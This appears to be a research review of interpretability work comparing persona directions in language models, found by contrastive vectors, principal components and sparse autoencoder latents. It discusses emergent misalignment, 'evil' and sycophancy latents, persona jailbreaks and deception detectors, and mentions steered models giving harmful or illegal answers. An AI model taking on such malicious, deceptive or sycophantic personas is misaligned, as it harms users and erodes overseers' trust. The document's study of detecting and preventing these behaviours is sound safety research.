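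To tell these explanations apart, researchers need to compare both vectors with the unsteered model. Suppose the average formality score is 0.50 without steering, 0.51 with the contrastive vector and 0.52 with the principal component, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The vectors differ by only 0.05 standard deviations, but neither works. If the steered averages were 0.80 and 0.81, the same small difference would be impressive because both vectors would work. Venkatesh and Kurapath plot trait scores for the contrastive vector as the steering strength rises from zero, and they report that it reliably shifts behavior. They give no such comparison for the principal component, so the apparent equivalence could be trivial.

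A small measured difference is also weak evidence that there is no difference. With 100 independent responses for each vector, the margin of error on Cohen's d is about ±0.28, so the true difference could exceed the 0.2 threshold even if the measured difference were zero.

However, when Venkatesh and Kurapath tested whether equivalence held across topics and genres, adding a perpendicular vector made a difference of about 0.7 standard deviations (Cohen's d) for truthfulness and agreeableness on the original kind of prompt. They attribute this to more variable classifier scores for these traits. But more variable scores would normally make Cohen's d smaller, because it divides by the standard deviation.

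### What behavior can still identify

These criticisms weaken the experiments more than the conclusion. Several vectors can have practically the same effect on a measured behavior even if the model has no exact null space. The best evidence for this is still the early-pretraining directions of Moskvoretskii and colleagues, which worked despite cosine similarities as low as about 0.3 with the final directions. Successful steering therefore doesn't show that a direction is the only one that would work.

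It is less clear that such directions work independently. A vector with a cosine of 0.3 to v still pushes the activation along v by 30 percent of its length, so this shared part could produce the whole effect. Researchers could check by removing the shared part and steering with what is left. If the remainder still brings out the persona, more than one direction serves, but if it does nothing, both vectors worked because of the part they share.

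Even if the null-space argument is entirely right, behavior still narrows down the possible vectors. In the toy example, every vector of the form (3, 4, x) steers in the same way, but (4, 3, x) does not. Steering experiments can therefore identify the (3, 4) that all the equivalent vectors share. Stated mathematically, the intermediate view is that the real pattern is what these vectors have in common, and any one of them is just a convenient way to write it down.

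The argument also applies only to steering. Monitoring uses the projection of an activation, which can depend heavily on parts of the vector that don't affect the output. For example, the activations (1, 1, 5) and (2, 2, −5) have projections of 1.4 and 2.8 onto (3, 4, 0), and about 5.2 and −3.5 onto (3, 4, 12). The vectors (3, 4, 0) and (3, 4, 12) steer identically, but as monitors they rank the two activations in opposite orders. An instrumentalist therefore has to say what a direction is a tool for.

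Researchers who can read activations also have more evidence than behavior alone. Venkatesh and Kurapath assume that researchers can observe activations, but the definition of equivalence they use compares only the model's outputs. The activations from a given set of prompts yield just one contrastive direction. A realist can therefore reply that if many directions would steer equally well and two methods still find nearly the same one, success at steering can't explain the agreement. The explanation must be something in the activations or something that the methods share.

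### Agreement between methods and the true factors

Instrumentalists need their tools to work on new prompts, where two vectors that used to be equivalent may have different effects. Suppose a new prompt's Jacobian copies the first and third entries of the activation instead of the first two. Steering with (3, 4, 0) now changes the logits by (3, 0), while steering with (3, 4, 12) changes them by (3, 12).

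Joshi and colleagues make a similar argument against a purely pragmatic approach, which Neel Nanda and colleagues advocated in 2025. In that approach, researchers choose measurable tasks that should indicate progress toward a larger goal, and judge their methods by the results on those tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test justifies a broader conclusion only if it rules out other internal explanations that would also pass the test but fail later. They think steering shows that a vector can be used to control behavior. To show that the vector corresponds to a variable in the model's own computation, researchers would need further evidence, for example that it works on different kinds of prompts and doesn't affect unrelated behavior.

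Such claims often go further than the evidence. Researchers compared 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers with the methods behind them and found that about half could be read as claiming more than the method had established. They attribute this mostly to the field's unsettled vocabulary rather than to unreliable findings.

Joshi and colleagues also distinguish whether different methods converge on equivalent descriptions of a model from whether any method recovers the true factors, the underlying variables that produced the data. They think convergence is arguably the easier question, and researchers can investigate it without knowing what the true factors are or even assuming that there are any.

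Methods can agree perfectly and still miss the true factors. Suppose a model represents malice along (1, 0) and bluntness along (0, 1), and every villain in the data is both malicious and blunt. The villains' activations are at (2, 2) and everyone else's are at (0, 0). The contrastive direction, scaled to length one, is then (0.71, 0.71). The first principal component is the same, apart from its sign, and a sparse autoencoder could rebuild all the data with a single latent in that direction. All three methods can therefore agree on a direction that has a cosine of only 0.71 with both malice and bluntness. More villains of the same kind would not separate the two factors. Researchers would need polite villains and blunt but decent characters.

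Two methods can also disagree when both are partly right. Joshi and colleagues point out that a concept may take up more than one dimension. If malice occupied a plane, one method might find (1, 0) and another (0, 1), depending on which kind of malice was more common in its data. The cosine similarity between these directions would be zero, even though each method had found part of the same concept.

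## How closely the directions coincide

Few researchers have published cosines between persona directions from different methods, and the values vary widely. A contrastive direction and a principal component can have a cosine above 0.7, while cosines between contrastive directions and single latents range from about 0.08 to nearly 0.4. The same cosine can mean different things in the two cases, because a latent is one of many thousands of candidates and may cover only part of a character.

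### The Assistant Axis and the first principal component

The highest values come from Lu and colleagues, whose Assistant Axis has a cosine above 0.60 with PC1 at every layer of three models and above 0.71 at the middle layers. Two directions with a cosine of 0.71 still differ substantially. Steering by one unit along PC1 would move the activation 0.71 units along the Assistant Axis and 0.70 units perpendicular to it. At a cosine of 0.60, the perpendicular movement would be 0.80 units, more than the 0.60 units along the axis.

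Lu and colleagues repeated their experiments with PC1 in place of the axis to see whether the difference matters. Steering with either direction had similar effects on how readily the models took on roles and how often persona jailbreaks succeeded. Projections onto PC1 showed the same drift away from the assistant in long conversations.

Qwen behaved a little differently. Steering away from the assistant along PC1 more often made it claim human experiences, whereas steering along the axis more often turned it into a mystical character. Strong steering with PC1 also produced less nonsense. These differences could come from the sideways movement or from the strength of the steering. Lu and colleagues found that mild steering along the axis makes models embody the role they are given, and that stronger steering makes them mystical. A step along PC1 moves the model less far along the axis than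 a step of the same size along the axis itself, so PC1 may act like a weaker version of the axis. Comparing the two at equal distances along the axis would help to distinguish these explanations.

PC1 was less dependable in base models. In the base version of Llama 3.1 70B, the default activation did not lie at one end of PC1, and steering gave ambiguous results. In Gemma's base model, steering with PC1 instead of the axis produced more statements of purpose about professional work and fewer about mental-health work.

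The biggest practical difference was in activation capping, a form of steering that acts only when a projection leaves its normal range, moving it back to the edge. In both Qwen and Llama, capping along PC1 reduced harmful answers to jailbreaks less than capping along the axis. The comparison is imperfect because Lu and colleagues ran the PC1 version on different software that lowered scores by 2 to 3 percent. Still, two directions with a cosine around 0.7 may be interchangeable for one purpose but not for another.

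Mahadik and Skapars (*Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, 2026) compared the two methods as detectors of deception and sycophancy. For deception, they had Llama 3.2-3B play eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, and seven honest ones, such as a whistleblower, along with the default assistant. They calculated the contrast between the two groups and the principal components of all the characters. They then scored responses from five other deception datasets by their projections onto these directions, without training on those datasets. They did the same for sycophancy, using ten characters, including a flatterer and a blunt advisor, and five other datasets. The contrastive direction and PC1 were consistently the best detectors, while later components were less reliable.

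Mahadik and Skapars don't report the cosine between the two directions. It is probably high, because they built the cast from two opposing groups, and PC1 has to follow the contrast when such groups are far enough apart. But two directions can perform similarly as detectors without being similar. For example, if three responses have activations at (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), projecting them onto (1, 0) or (0, 1) gives the same order, although the cosine between those directions is 0.

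Nor is agreement between the two methods always high, since Venkatesh and Kurapath's cosines for traits such as formality ranged from −0.54 to 0.32.

### Contrastive directions and latents

*Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison between a contrastive persona direction and a learned dictionary. A crosscoder is a variant of the sparse autoencoder that works on two models at once. It computes a single set of latent scores from a pair of activations, one from the original model and one from the fine-tuned model, then rebuilds each activation with a separate decoder. Every latent therefore has two decoder vectors, one for each model. If the fine-tuned model's vector is much longer than the original model's, the latent probably represents something that fine-tuning added or strengthened.

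Ordinary crosscoders use most of their capacity on what the two models have in common. Kassem and colleagues reserved 80 percent of the dictionary for differences and added a penalty for errors in predicting the gap between the two models' activations. To check whether the method would find differences where there are none, they ran it on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B. Every latent in the reserved part of the dictionary had two vectors of nearly equal length, and none of these latents passed the later tests.

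For the comparison, Kassem and colleagues used a dictionary of 17,920 latents and a version of Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on risky financial advice. They calculated an "evil" direction using Chen and colleagues' contrastive pipeline. Of all the latents, the one that best controlled misalignment also had the highest cosine with this direction, but the cosine was only 0.171. Kassem and colleagues say earlier work found values approaching 0.4.

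They also report a cosine of 0.175 for a "refusal persona", but it is unclear whether this is the same latent's cosine with a second direction or a separate refusal latent's cosine with the "evil" direction. If it is the latter, a latent that makes the model refuse requests would be as close to the "evil" direction as one that makes it misbehave. Both latents might be picking up the harmful subject matter of the conversations instead of a character.

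The passages that activate the misalignment latent also suggest that its direction is a mixture. They include sexual role-play, manipulative persuasion and talk of cryptocurrency investments. The fine-tuning data was about finance, so part of the direction may represent that topic. Telling a model to be evil gives it no particular reason to discuss investments, so the contrastive direction would lack that part.

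*Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* (2025) gives cosines for twenty more latents. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on bad medical advice, then subtracted each original model's average activation from the fine-tuned model's, using only the last token before each answer. From each model's dictionary of 131,072 latents, they took the 200 with the highest cosines to this difference, then chose the ten that seemed most relevant to misalignment. The chosen latents had cosines between 0.079 and 0.134 in Llama, and between 0.077 and 0.141 in Qwen.

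These values can't serve as an independent check, because the researchers used the same cosine to draw up the shortlist. The order within the lists is more informative, because it shows that a latent that looks more like a villain is not necessarily closer to the direction in which fine-tuning moved the model. In Llama, a latent for an evil persona has a cosine of 0.081, even though steering with it makes the model write a request for a nuclear meltdown. In Qwen, a latent for sarcasm has the highest cosine, 0.141, while the latent for fictional villains has 0.083 and one for malicious computer code has 0.077.

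Other researchers combine the methods without comparing them. Courtis and Hu (2026), in *Mechanistic Personality Analysis of LLMs Steering Personality via Latent Feature Interventions*, ranked a sparse autoencoder's latents by how far their scores differed between outgoing and reserved prompts, then steered with the top-ranked ones. This may be a good way to build a steering vector, but it can't show whether a sparse autoencoder alone would have led to the same direction, because the contrast between prompts determined which latents they used.

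The table gives the direct comparisons for each pair of methods.

| Pair | Source | What was compared | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrastive and principal component | Lu and colleagues | Assistant Axis and role PC1 in three models | Cosine above 0.60 at all layers and above 0.71 at the middle layer |
| Contrastive and principal component | Mahadik and Skapars | Both directions as detectors of deception and sycophancy | Both among the best detectors; no cosine given |
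| Contrastive and latent | Kassem and colleagues | "Evil" direction and main misalignment latent in Qwen2.5-7B | Cosine of 0.171; earlier work approached 0.4 |
| Contrastive and latent | *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* | Shift after fine-tuning and ten chosen latents in Llama-3.1-8B | Cosines of 0.079 to 0.134 |
| Contrastive and latent | *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* | The same for Qwen2.5-7B | Cosines of 0.077 to 0.141 |
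| Principal component and latent | None found | | |

No one seems to have published a cosine between a persona principal component and a persona latent, and the cosines for the other two pairs don't determine it. Suppose that, in a single model, a contrastive direction had a cosine of 0.71 with PC1 and 0.171 with a latent. The cosine between PC1 and the latent could then be anything from −0.57 to 0.82. To guarantee that it was positive, the squares of the two known cosines would have to add up to more than 1, so with one at 0.71, the other would have to be above 0.70.

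### How high a cosine chance can produce

The cosine between two random directions in d dimensions averages zero, with a standard deviation of 1/√d. Activations in Qwen2.5-7B have 3,584 entries, so the standard deviation is about 0.017. A cosine of 0.171 is therefore about ten standard deviations above zero.

This exaggerates the case when researchers search a whole dictionary for the best match. The highest of 18,000 random draws is typically about four standard deviations above the average, so the best of 18,000 random latents would reach about 0.07. The best of 131,072 would also reach about 0.07, and the lowest of the top 200 would be at about 0.05. The highest values in *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* are therefore about twice what random directions would give, and the lowest are closer to the top-200 cutoff.

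However, activations vary unevenly across the available space. Most of their variation may lie in far fewer dimensions, and so may most of both the contrastive direction and the latents. If there were only about 100 such dimensions, the cosines between random latents and the contrastive direction would have a standard deviation of 0.1, and the highest of 18,000 would be roughly 0.4. The highest known cosine between a contrastive persona direction and a latent would then be no better than chance. A best match of 0.171 would be expected by chance if there were about 530 dimensions.

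Kassem and colleagues have a reply to this, because they identified the misalignment latent from the lengths of its decoder vectors and from steering before finding that its cosine ranked highest of 17,920. If every latent were equally likely to rank first, the chance of this one doing so by luck would be 1 in 17,920, however few dimensions the activations fill. But some latents may be more likely to rank first than others. A latent that marks what fine-tuning changed might lie along the directions in which activations vary most, and so might the "evil" direction, even if the two had nothing else in common.

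Researchers could measure the chance level by calculating contrastive directions for dozens of unrelated properties, such as writing in the past tense or giving distances in miles, and finding the latent closest to each one. The result for "evil" would be ordinary if these best matches usually had a cosine around 0.17, but unusually high if their cosines were usually around 0.07.

### Disagreement or a composite

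A low cosine can also occur when two methods agree completely, as in the earlier example of 100 perpendicular latents that rise together. In general, the sum of n such latents has length √n, so its cosine with each of them is

1/√n

This is 0.41 for six latents and 0.171 for 34. The earlier values near 0.4 would fit a direction made of about six equal parts, and the value from Kassem and colleagues would fit one made of about 34. The latents together would describe the direction perfectly, even though no single latent would be very similar to it.

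Researchers can tell a composite from a real disagreement by checking how much of the contrastive direction a few latents can rebuild. They find the combination of, say, 34 latents that comes closest to the direction and calculate what share of the direction's squared length it accounts for. In the ideal composite above, the share would be 100 percent. For a direction unrelated to the dictionary, the 34 best of 17,920 random latents would account for only about 10 percent. The number of latents has to be small and fixed in advance, because a few thousand can rebuild any direction.

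The cosines from *Finding “misaligned persona” features in open-weight models* allow a rough version of this test. If the ten chosen latents were perpendicular, the share of the difference between the models that they rebuild would be the sum of their squared cosines. That sum is 11 percent in Llama and 9 percent in Qwen, compared with about 4 percent for the ten best of 131,072 random directions. The true shares are probably somewhat lower, because some of the latents overlap. Qwen's list, for example, includes two latents for sarcasm.

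So about nine-tenths of the difference lies outside these latents. But when the researchers ablated all ten, the models gave far fewer misaligned answers and stayed coherent. A small part of the difference may therefore cause much of the bad behavior, while the rest may reflect other effects of fine-tuning, such as the style of medical answers. If so, we should expect a low cosine between the contrast and the persona latents, because the contrast includes those other effects too. However, the researchers chose these latents for their relevance, not to reconstruct the difference, so other latents on the shortlist might account for much more of it.

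*Can sparse autoencoders be used to decompose and interpret steering vectors?* (2024) argues that running the test by passing the contrastive direction through the sparse autoencoder, as if it were an ordinary activation, can be misleading. One reason is that the autoencoder's scores can't be negative. When a model becomes malicious, some latents become less active, such as those for refusing requests, so the contrast should contain them with a minus sign. For example, suppose the dictionary has latents (1, 0) and (0, 1) and the contrast is (3, −4). The contrast is exactly 3 times the first latent minus 4 times the second, but with non-negative scores the best the autoencoder can do is (3, 0), which misses 64 percent of the squared length.

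The encoder also subtracts an offset from every activation, but taking the difference of two averages already removes that offset. It is safer to encode the original activations first and then take the difference between the average scores, as in model diffing. Alternatively, gradient pursuit fits a sparse combination of latents to the direction itself. Even a good fit needs checking. In an earlier experiment on GPT-2 XL, some of the latents in a steering vector seemed irrelevant to the behavior, and removing them sometimes improved the steering.

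Kassem and colleagues suggest that their cosine is low because their latent combines several kinds of misbehavior, whereas earlier researchers found narrower latents for particular personas. They also trained a dictionary of about 114,000 latents, in which roughly six related latents replaced the one or two that had dominated before.

The numbers fit this explanation if the "evil" direction overlaps with only one of the six latents. Suppose the broad latent is the sum of six perpendicular parts of equal length, and the "evil" direction has a cosine of 0.4 with one part and 0 with the others. Its cosine with the broad latent is 0.4/√6, or about 0.16. If it had a cosine of 0.4 with all six parts, its cosine with the broad latent would be 6 × 0.4/√6, or about 0.98. Combining several kinds of misbehavior therefore lowers the cosine only if the contrastive direction is narrow, and a narrow direction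 is surprising for a trait as general as evil. Kassem and colleagues could test their explanation by measuring the cosine between each of the six latents and the "evil" direction.

### How stable the dictionary is

A contrastive direction can't reliably match a sparse dictionary if the dictionary changes each time it is trained. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders that differed only in their random seed. In a dictionary of 131,000 latents for one part of Llama 3 8B, only about 30 percent of the latents reappeared when they trained it again with a different seed. TopK designs, like the one Wang and colleagues used, depended more on the seed than some older designs did.

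The size of the dictionary matters too. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) compared dictionaries of 768 and 1,536 latents for GPT-2. Many latents in the larger dictionary had close counterparts in the smaller one, including one pair with a cosine of 0.99, but a long tail had no good match. The study also found that the cosine between two decoder vectors is a good guide to how similarly their latents activate when it is above 0.5. The cosines between contrastive persona directions and latents are all below 0.5, so they may be a worse guide.

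Random error in training the dictionary is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the low cosines between contrastive directions and latents. Suppose the model has a true direction for malice, and each training run finds this direction plus a random error. If the true direction has a cosine of c with the latent from each run, the latents from two runs have a cosine of c² with each other. So if two runs produced latents with a cosine of 0.3, each would still have a cosine of √0.3, or 0.55, with the true direction. For random error alone to bring the cosine down to 0.171, the two latents would need a cosine of only 0.03, and researchers who retrained the dictionary would hardly recognize the latent. But Kassem and colleagues found latents with similar effects when they changed the size of the dictionary.

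Studies that use the same dictionary can't detect this instability. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* found four latents in Llama that cause misalignment, three of which *Finding "misaligned persona" features in open-weight models* had already reported. Both also reported one of the same latents in Qwen. The two groups fine-tuned their models on different data, and one ranked latents by average scores while the other used cosine. But both used the dictionaries that the earlier group had released, so the overlap shows that the choice of latents is fairly stable, not that a newly trained dictionary would contain them.

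### Similar directions and similar effects

When judging whether two methods found the same character, what the directions do may matter more than the angle between them. *Improving Steering Vectors by Targeting Sparse Autoencoder Features* (2024) describes an early search for wedding-related latents in a small Gemma model. Searching for similar decoder vectors found latents for parents and siblings, while searching for similar effects found latents for wedding invitations, ceremonies, and the bride and groom. Only the latents for "wedding", "marriage" and "wife" turned up in both searches. The researchers judged by eye which latents belonged together, so this is one suggestive example, but it shows how two latents can do related things without pointing the same way.

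A high cosine with the contrast is also weak evidence that a latent affects behavior. *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* found no correlation between how much a latent's activity rose after fine-tuning and how well it induced misalignment when steered. The researchers also steered with 50 latents chosen at random from the 200 that had shifted most. In Llama, these produced coherent misaligned answers 0.06 percent of the time on average at their best steering strengths, compared with 2.22 percent for latents the researchers had picked by their descriptions.

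Cosine similarity may be the wrong measure, because it gives every dimension the same weight. For example, the vectors (1, 3) and (1, −3) have a cosine of −0.8, but if only the first entry relates to the persona, they are the same for that purpose. *When Cosine Similarity Fails to Reflect Linearly Accessible Structure in Dialogue Models* (2026) recommends projecting activations onto a subspace fitted to the task before taking the cosine. In dialogue, this recovered persona structure that the plain cosine missed.

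Fitting a subspace makes agreement easier to find, though, even when it is meaningless. In a one-dimensional subspace, any two directions with the same sign have a cosine of 1. Researchers therefore need to fit the subspace on separate data and show that directions for unrelated traits don't agree equally well within it.

### What partial agreement supports

Evidence from several methods is often discordant, and appeals to robustness then give little guidance, as the philosopher Jacob Stegenga points out in *Robustness, Discordance, and Relevance* (2009). Many writers on robustness assume instead that the methods agree. Discordant evidence can be inconsistent, with one method supporting a claim and another counting against it. It can also be incongruous, meaning that the methods measure such different things that scientists can't say how one result bears on the other.

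Most comparisons between contrastive directions and latents are between unlike things. Kassem and colleagues compared the effect of an instruction to be evil with a latent that emerged from fine-tuning on financial advice. The cosine of 0.171 between them doesn't contradict either method, nor does it count as a successful or failed replication. Either method could fail such a test only if researchers posed a clearer question, such as how much of one direction a few latents should reconstruct. Kassem and colleagues offered their explanation after seeing the result, and without a standard set in advance, researchers could interpret almost any positive cosine as agreement.

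Partial agreement supports some claims better than others. A cosine of 0.171 is strong evidence against the claim that the two methods found the same direction, because only 3 percent of one direction's squared length lies along the other. It is some evidence for the weaker claim that the latent is one component of what changes when a model acts evil. But the directions could also overlap because both involve something incidental, such as violent vocabulary.

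Suppose a researcher starts out thinking that these three explanations are equally likely. Suppose also, with invented numbers, that the probability of a cosine around 0.17 is 0.01 if the directions are the same, 0.3 if the latent is a component and 0.1 if the overlap is incidental. After the researcher observes such a cosine, the probabilities of the three explanations become 0.02, 0.73 and 0.24. But if directions for unrelated properties regularly reached 0.17, the 0.1 might have to rise to 0.3. The second and third explanations would then be equally likely, at 0.49 each, and the cosine would no longer help to choose between them.

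## Whether the agreement singles out a persona

Two methods can agree on a direction for "evil" without picking out a malicious character, because they might agree just as well on "rude" or "sarcastic" and find almost the same direction each time. Psychologists have long had this problem with tests of personality and intelligence. Campbell and Fiske (1959), in *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix*, argued that a test must agree with other ways of measuring the same trait (convergent validity) and must not agree too closely with measures of other traits (discriminant validity).

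### Which cosines must be high and which must be low

One test that failed in this way was meant to measure social intelligence. Its subtests included memory for names and faces, sense of humor, and recognizing other people's mental states. The psychologist R. L. Thorndike found in 1936 that these three subtests correlated only 0.23 to 0.31 with one another. As Campbell and Fiske arrange the data, the social subtests correlated 0.29 to 0.40 with different kinds of subtests from an ordinary test of mental alertness. The social subtests correlated at least as strongly with the other test as with each other, so there was no sign of a separate ability.

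The method of measurement can also produce correlations. In a 1934 study, schoolchildren's ratings of their classmates' courtesy and honesty correlated at 0.74, but the courtesy ratings correlated at only 0.13 with a word-association test of courtesy. The children may have given the classmates they liked high ratings on everything.

For persona directions, the smallest useful comparison involves two personas and two methods. These invented cosines would pass:

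| | Evil, contrastive | Flattering, contrastive | Evil, latent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering, contrastive | 0.30 (low) | | |
| Evil, latent | **0.60 (high)** | 0.10 (lowest) | |
| Flattering, latent | 0.15 (lowest) | **0.55 (high)** | 0.20 (low) |

The two cosines in bold compare the same persona across methods. They must be higher than the 0.10 and 0.15, which compare different personas across methods. They should also be higher than the 0.30 and 0.20, which compare different personas within one method, because otherwise the choice of method matters more than the choice of persona. With three or more personas, Campbell and Fiske would also expect the personas to be related in the same way under both methods. For example, if villains are closer to liars than to flatterers among the contrastive directions, the same should hold among the latents.

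If all six cosines were instead 0.6, the methods would agree on each persona at least as well as before, but the evil latent would match the flattering direction as closely as the evil one. Both methods might then have found something the two personas share, such as a willingness to mislead the user.

Marsh, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby*, point out that the original guidelines have no formal significance tests and don't account for measurement error. Such error can change which of two cosines is larger. Suppose a latent's true cosine is 0.6 with its own persona's direction and 0.4 with another's, but noise halves the first measurement. The researchers would then see 0.3 and 0.4, and assign the latent to the wrong persona.

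Campbell and Fiske complained that most psychologists published only fragments of such a matrix, like one trait measured in two ways or several traits measured in one way. Persona research has much the same gap. Lu and colleagues compared one persona, the assistant, across two methods, and Wang and colleagues' ten latents all come from one method.

### Evil and refusal in one dictionary

Kassem and colleagues come closest to reporting a cross-method matrix with two personas. They give cosines of 0.171 for a "toxic persona" and 0.175 for a "refusal persona", but it is unclear which latents and directions they compared. In the appendix, they attribute both cosines to latent 14016, the main misalignment latent, and say that no other latent has a higher cosine with "the persona directions", but they describe calculating only one such direction, for "evil". In the main text, they say that the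 comparison also covered latent 401, a separate refusal latent in the same dictionary.

If both numbers belong to latent 14016, that latent is as close to a refusal direction as to an evil direction. It would fail the test of discriminant validity, because a model that refuses requests and one that encourages crime behave in nearly opposite ways.

The test fails in the same way if 0.175 is the refusal latent's cosine with the "evil" direction, but this reading is less likely because it contradicts the claim that latent 14016 ranks highest. A third possibility is that each latent was compared with its own persona's direction. Both numbers would then belong in the bold cells of the matrix, and judging them would require the two cosines between each latent and the other persona's direction.

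The latents' effects are easier to tell apart. Adding the misalignment latent makes the model give harmful answers. Adding the refusal latent makes it refuse even harmless requests, and subtracting that latent makes it comply with harmful ones. The dictionary therefore has separate latents for the two behaviors, whether or not the contrastive direction separates them.

### Ten latents and 240 traits

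Wang and colleagues compared the decoder vectors of their ten misalignment latents to check whether all ten represented the same concept. The vectors were significantly more similar than those of random latents, but not equivalent. Some similarity is expected, because the researchers chose all ten latents for raising the same misalignment score. If each vector had a cosine similarity of 0.4 with a single direction that raises the score, and the vectors had nothing else in common, any two would have a cosine similarity of 0.16.

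Better evidence that the latents differ is that they produce different kinds of misbehavior. Steering with the toxic persona latent leads to illegal recommendations, while steering with one of the sarcasm latents leads to false statements. The latent for sarcasm in fiction has the strongest effect on satirical or absurd answers. If every latent only increased general harmfulness, steering with any of them should produce the same mix of bad behavior in different amounts. Fine-tuning on obviously wrong advice, which tends to raise the activation of the latent for sarcasm in fiction, also leads to more satirical or absurd answers than fine-tuning on subtly wrong advice. However, this match between a latent and a behavior rests on one training run per dataset, and it may reflect a single difference between two kinds of data.

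The fine-tuned models also differ from one another. Models trained on bad advice tend to give users harmful advice, while those trained on insecure code more often mention a desire for control or violations of privacy.

But different behaviors don't necessarily come from different characters. Wang and colleagues gave nine of the ten latents labels that refer to sarcasm or something close to it, fiction, or narration, and labeled the tenth a toxic persona. Two of the nine labels, "misc. fiction/narration" and "first person narrative", describe kinds of text. These latents may raise misalignment because a model that treats a conversation as a story is more likely to write a villain's lines.

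Contrastive directions for different traits also overlap. Lu and colleagues found that four principal components explain 70 percent of the variance among their 240 trait directions in Gemma and in Qwen, which sets a lower limit on how similar the directions are. If the directions all have the same length after centering, their average squared cosine is the sum of the squares of the components' shares of the variance. Four equal shares of 17.5 percent contribute 4 × 0.175² ≈ 0.12 to that sum, and unequal shares would contribute more. The root-mean-square cosine between different traits, excluding each direction's comparison with itself, is therefore at least 0.34.

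That is twice the 0.171 that Kassem and colleagues found for one persona across two methods. The two numbers come from different models and aren't directly comparable, but they suggest that one method's directions for different traits may be closer together than two methods' directions for the same persona. The trait directions may overlap because language models wrote all the instructions, or because malicious characters in real text are often rude as well. Comparing latents for the same traits would help to separate these explanations, because a real association should show up among the latents too.

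### Persona directions with the wording held constant

*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, a 2026 preprint by the independent researcher Mohammed Nadaf, tests most directly whether a persona direction is just a direction for style or topic. Nadaf used Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, an open model, before any misalignment fine-tuning. The model answered a question under a neutral instruction, then processed that answer twice, once after an instruction describing a writer who gives dangerously reckless and harmful guidance, and once after an instruction describing a cautious and helpful writer. Nadaf subtracted the average activations under one of these two instructions from those under the other.

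The answer is identical both times, so the difference can't come from how the two characters write. This removes a major weakness of ordinary contrastive directions. But the instructions still contain different words, such as "harmful" and "helpful", and traces of those words may remain in the model as it processes the answer.

Nadaf repeated this for 12 questions in each of four domains: medicine, finance, sports and code. With 24 layers, that gave 288 differences per domain, which Nadaf reduced to the four directions that best captured them. Nadaf used the same procedure to produce comparison sets for topic and for style, with style contrasts such as formal and casual or terse and florid.

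To compare two sets of four directions, Nadaf calculated the principal angles θ₁ to θ₄, which are the angles between the sets once each has been rotated to line up with the other as closely as possible. The overlap is

(cos²θ₁ + cos²θ₂ + cos²θ₃ + cos²θ₄) / 4

The overlap is 1 if the two sets of directions span the same space and 0 if they are perpendicular. For example, two planes that share one direction and are otherwise at right angles have an overlap of (1 + 0)/2 = 0.5. Random sets of four directions in this model's 5,120 dimensions would have an average overlap of 4/5,120, or about 0.00078.

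The persona sets from different domains overlapped by 0.513 on average, about 657 times that level, and pairs of domains ranged from 0.479 to 0.545. But the style sets overlapped even more, at 0.801. Nadaf attributes this to formal and casual writing differing in much the same way whether the subject is medicine or code. A high overlap across domains therefore shows that a contrast is consistent, but not that it is about character.

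Nadaf then combined the four domains into a core of eight directions for each type of contrast, and measured how much of the persona core lies within the other cores. In the table, the diagonal cells compare the same type of contrast across domains, and the other cells compare the cores of different types.

| | Persona | Style | Topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persona | 0.513 | 0.182 | 0.097 |
| Style | | 0.801 | not given |
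| Topic | | | 0.455 |

The persona core's overlaps with style and topic are both below 0.30, the limit Nadaf had set in advance. The overlap across domains is 0.513, which is 2.8 times the overlap with style and exceeds the factor of two that Nadaf had required.

However, an average over eight directions can hide a close match. If one direction lay entirely within the style core and the other seven had overlaps of only 0.065, the average would still be 0.182. Nadaf reports that only the first one or two of the eight correlations between the cores are appreciable, so the resemblance to style does seem to be concentrated in one or two directions. It matters a great deal whether those are the directions that affect behavior.

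The table gives good evidence of discriminant validity but much less of convergent validity. Campbell and Fiske distinguish reliability, which is agreement between very similar methods, from validity, which requires agreement between methods that are as different as possible. Nadaf's four domains share a model, a procedure and an instruction template, so their agreement is closer to reliability. It doesn't show that a sparse autoencoder would find the same core.

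### Removing and adding the persona directions

Nadaf also tested whether these directions affect behavior, using up to four persona directions at each of three layers. In the first experiment, Nadaf fine-tuned the model on risky financial advice while removing these directions from its activations, then stopped removing them before testing it. After ordinary fine-tuning, 27.7 percent of the model's answers were misaligned. With the persona directions removed during training, none of the 2,100 answers were misaligned. Removing the same number of random directions instead resulted in a rate of 27.5 percent.

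In the second experiment, Nadaf added the leading persona direction at each layer to the original model. As the strength rose from 10 to 30 percent of the typical length of an activation, the share of misaligned answers rose from 0.0 to 45.4 percent, and at least 98 percent of the answers remained coherent. A random direction produced no misaligned answers at these strengths.

The assistant direction could have explained the first result, because the persona directions had an average cosine of 0.565 with it. To check this, Nadaf subtracted the part of the persona directions that overlapped with the assistant direction, and removed only the remainder during fine-tuning. The rate was still 0.0 percent, so the effect doesn't depend on that overlap.

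Random directions are a weak control, though, because the model may hardly use them. Nadaf acknowledges this and didn't run a control with directions that carry as much of the activation as the persona ones. Nadaf compared the geometry with style and topic, but the listed experiments don't include removing or adding the style or topic directions. This is the more serious gap for judging whether the effect is specific to personas, because if removing the style directions also prevented misalignment, the first experiment would be no evidence for personas over style.

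Removing the persona directions also prevented the model from learning the narrow behavior in the training data. After ordinary fine-tuning, it gave reckless answers to 90.2 percent of financial questions, but with the directions removed, it gave none. Nadaf had set five percentage points as the largest acceptable drop. Reckless financial advice may be one expression of the character that Nadaf removed, so that removing the character necessarily removed both behaviors. But the procedure may instead have left the model unable to represent any bad character, and Nadaf says that the experiment can't tell these explanations apart. A model fine-tuned on harmless data kept its trained behavior under the same procedure, but the scoring counted any well-behaved answer as a success, so this result doesn't help decide between them.

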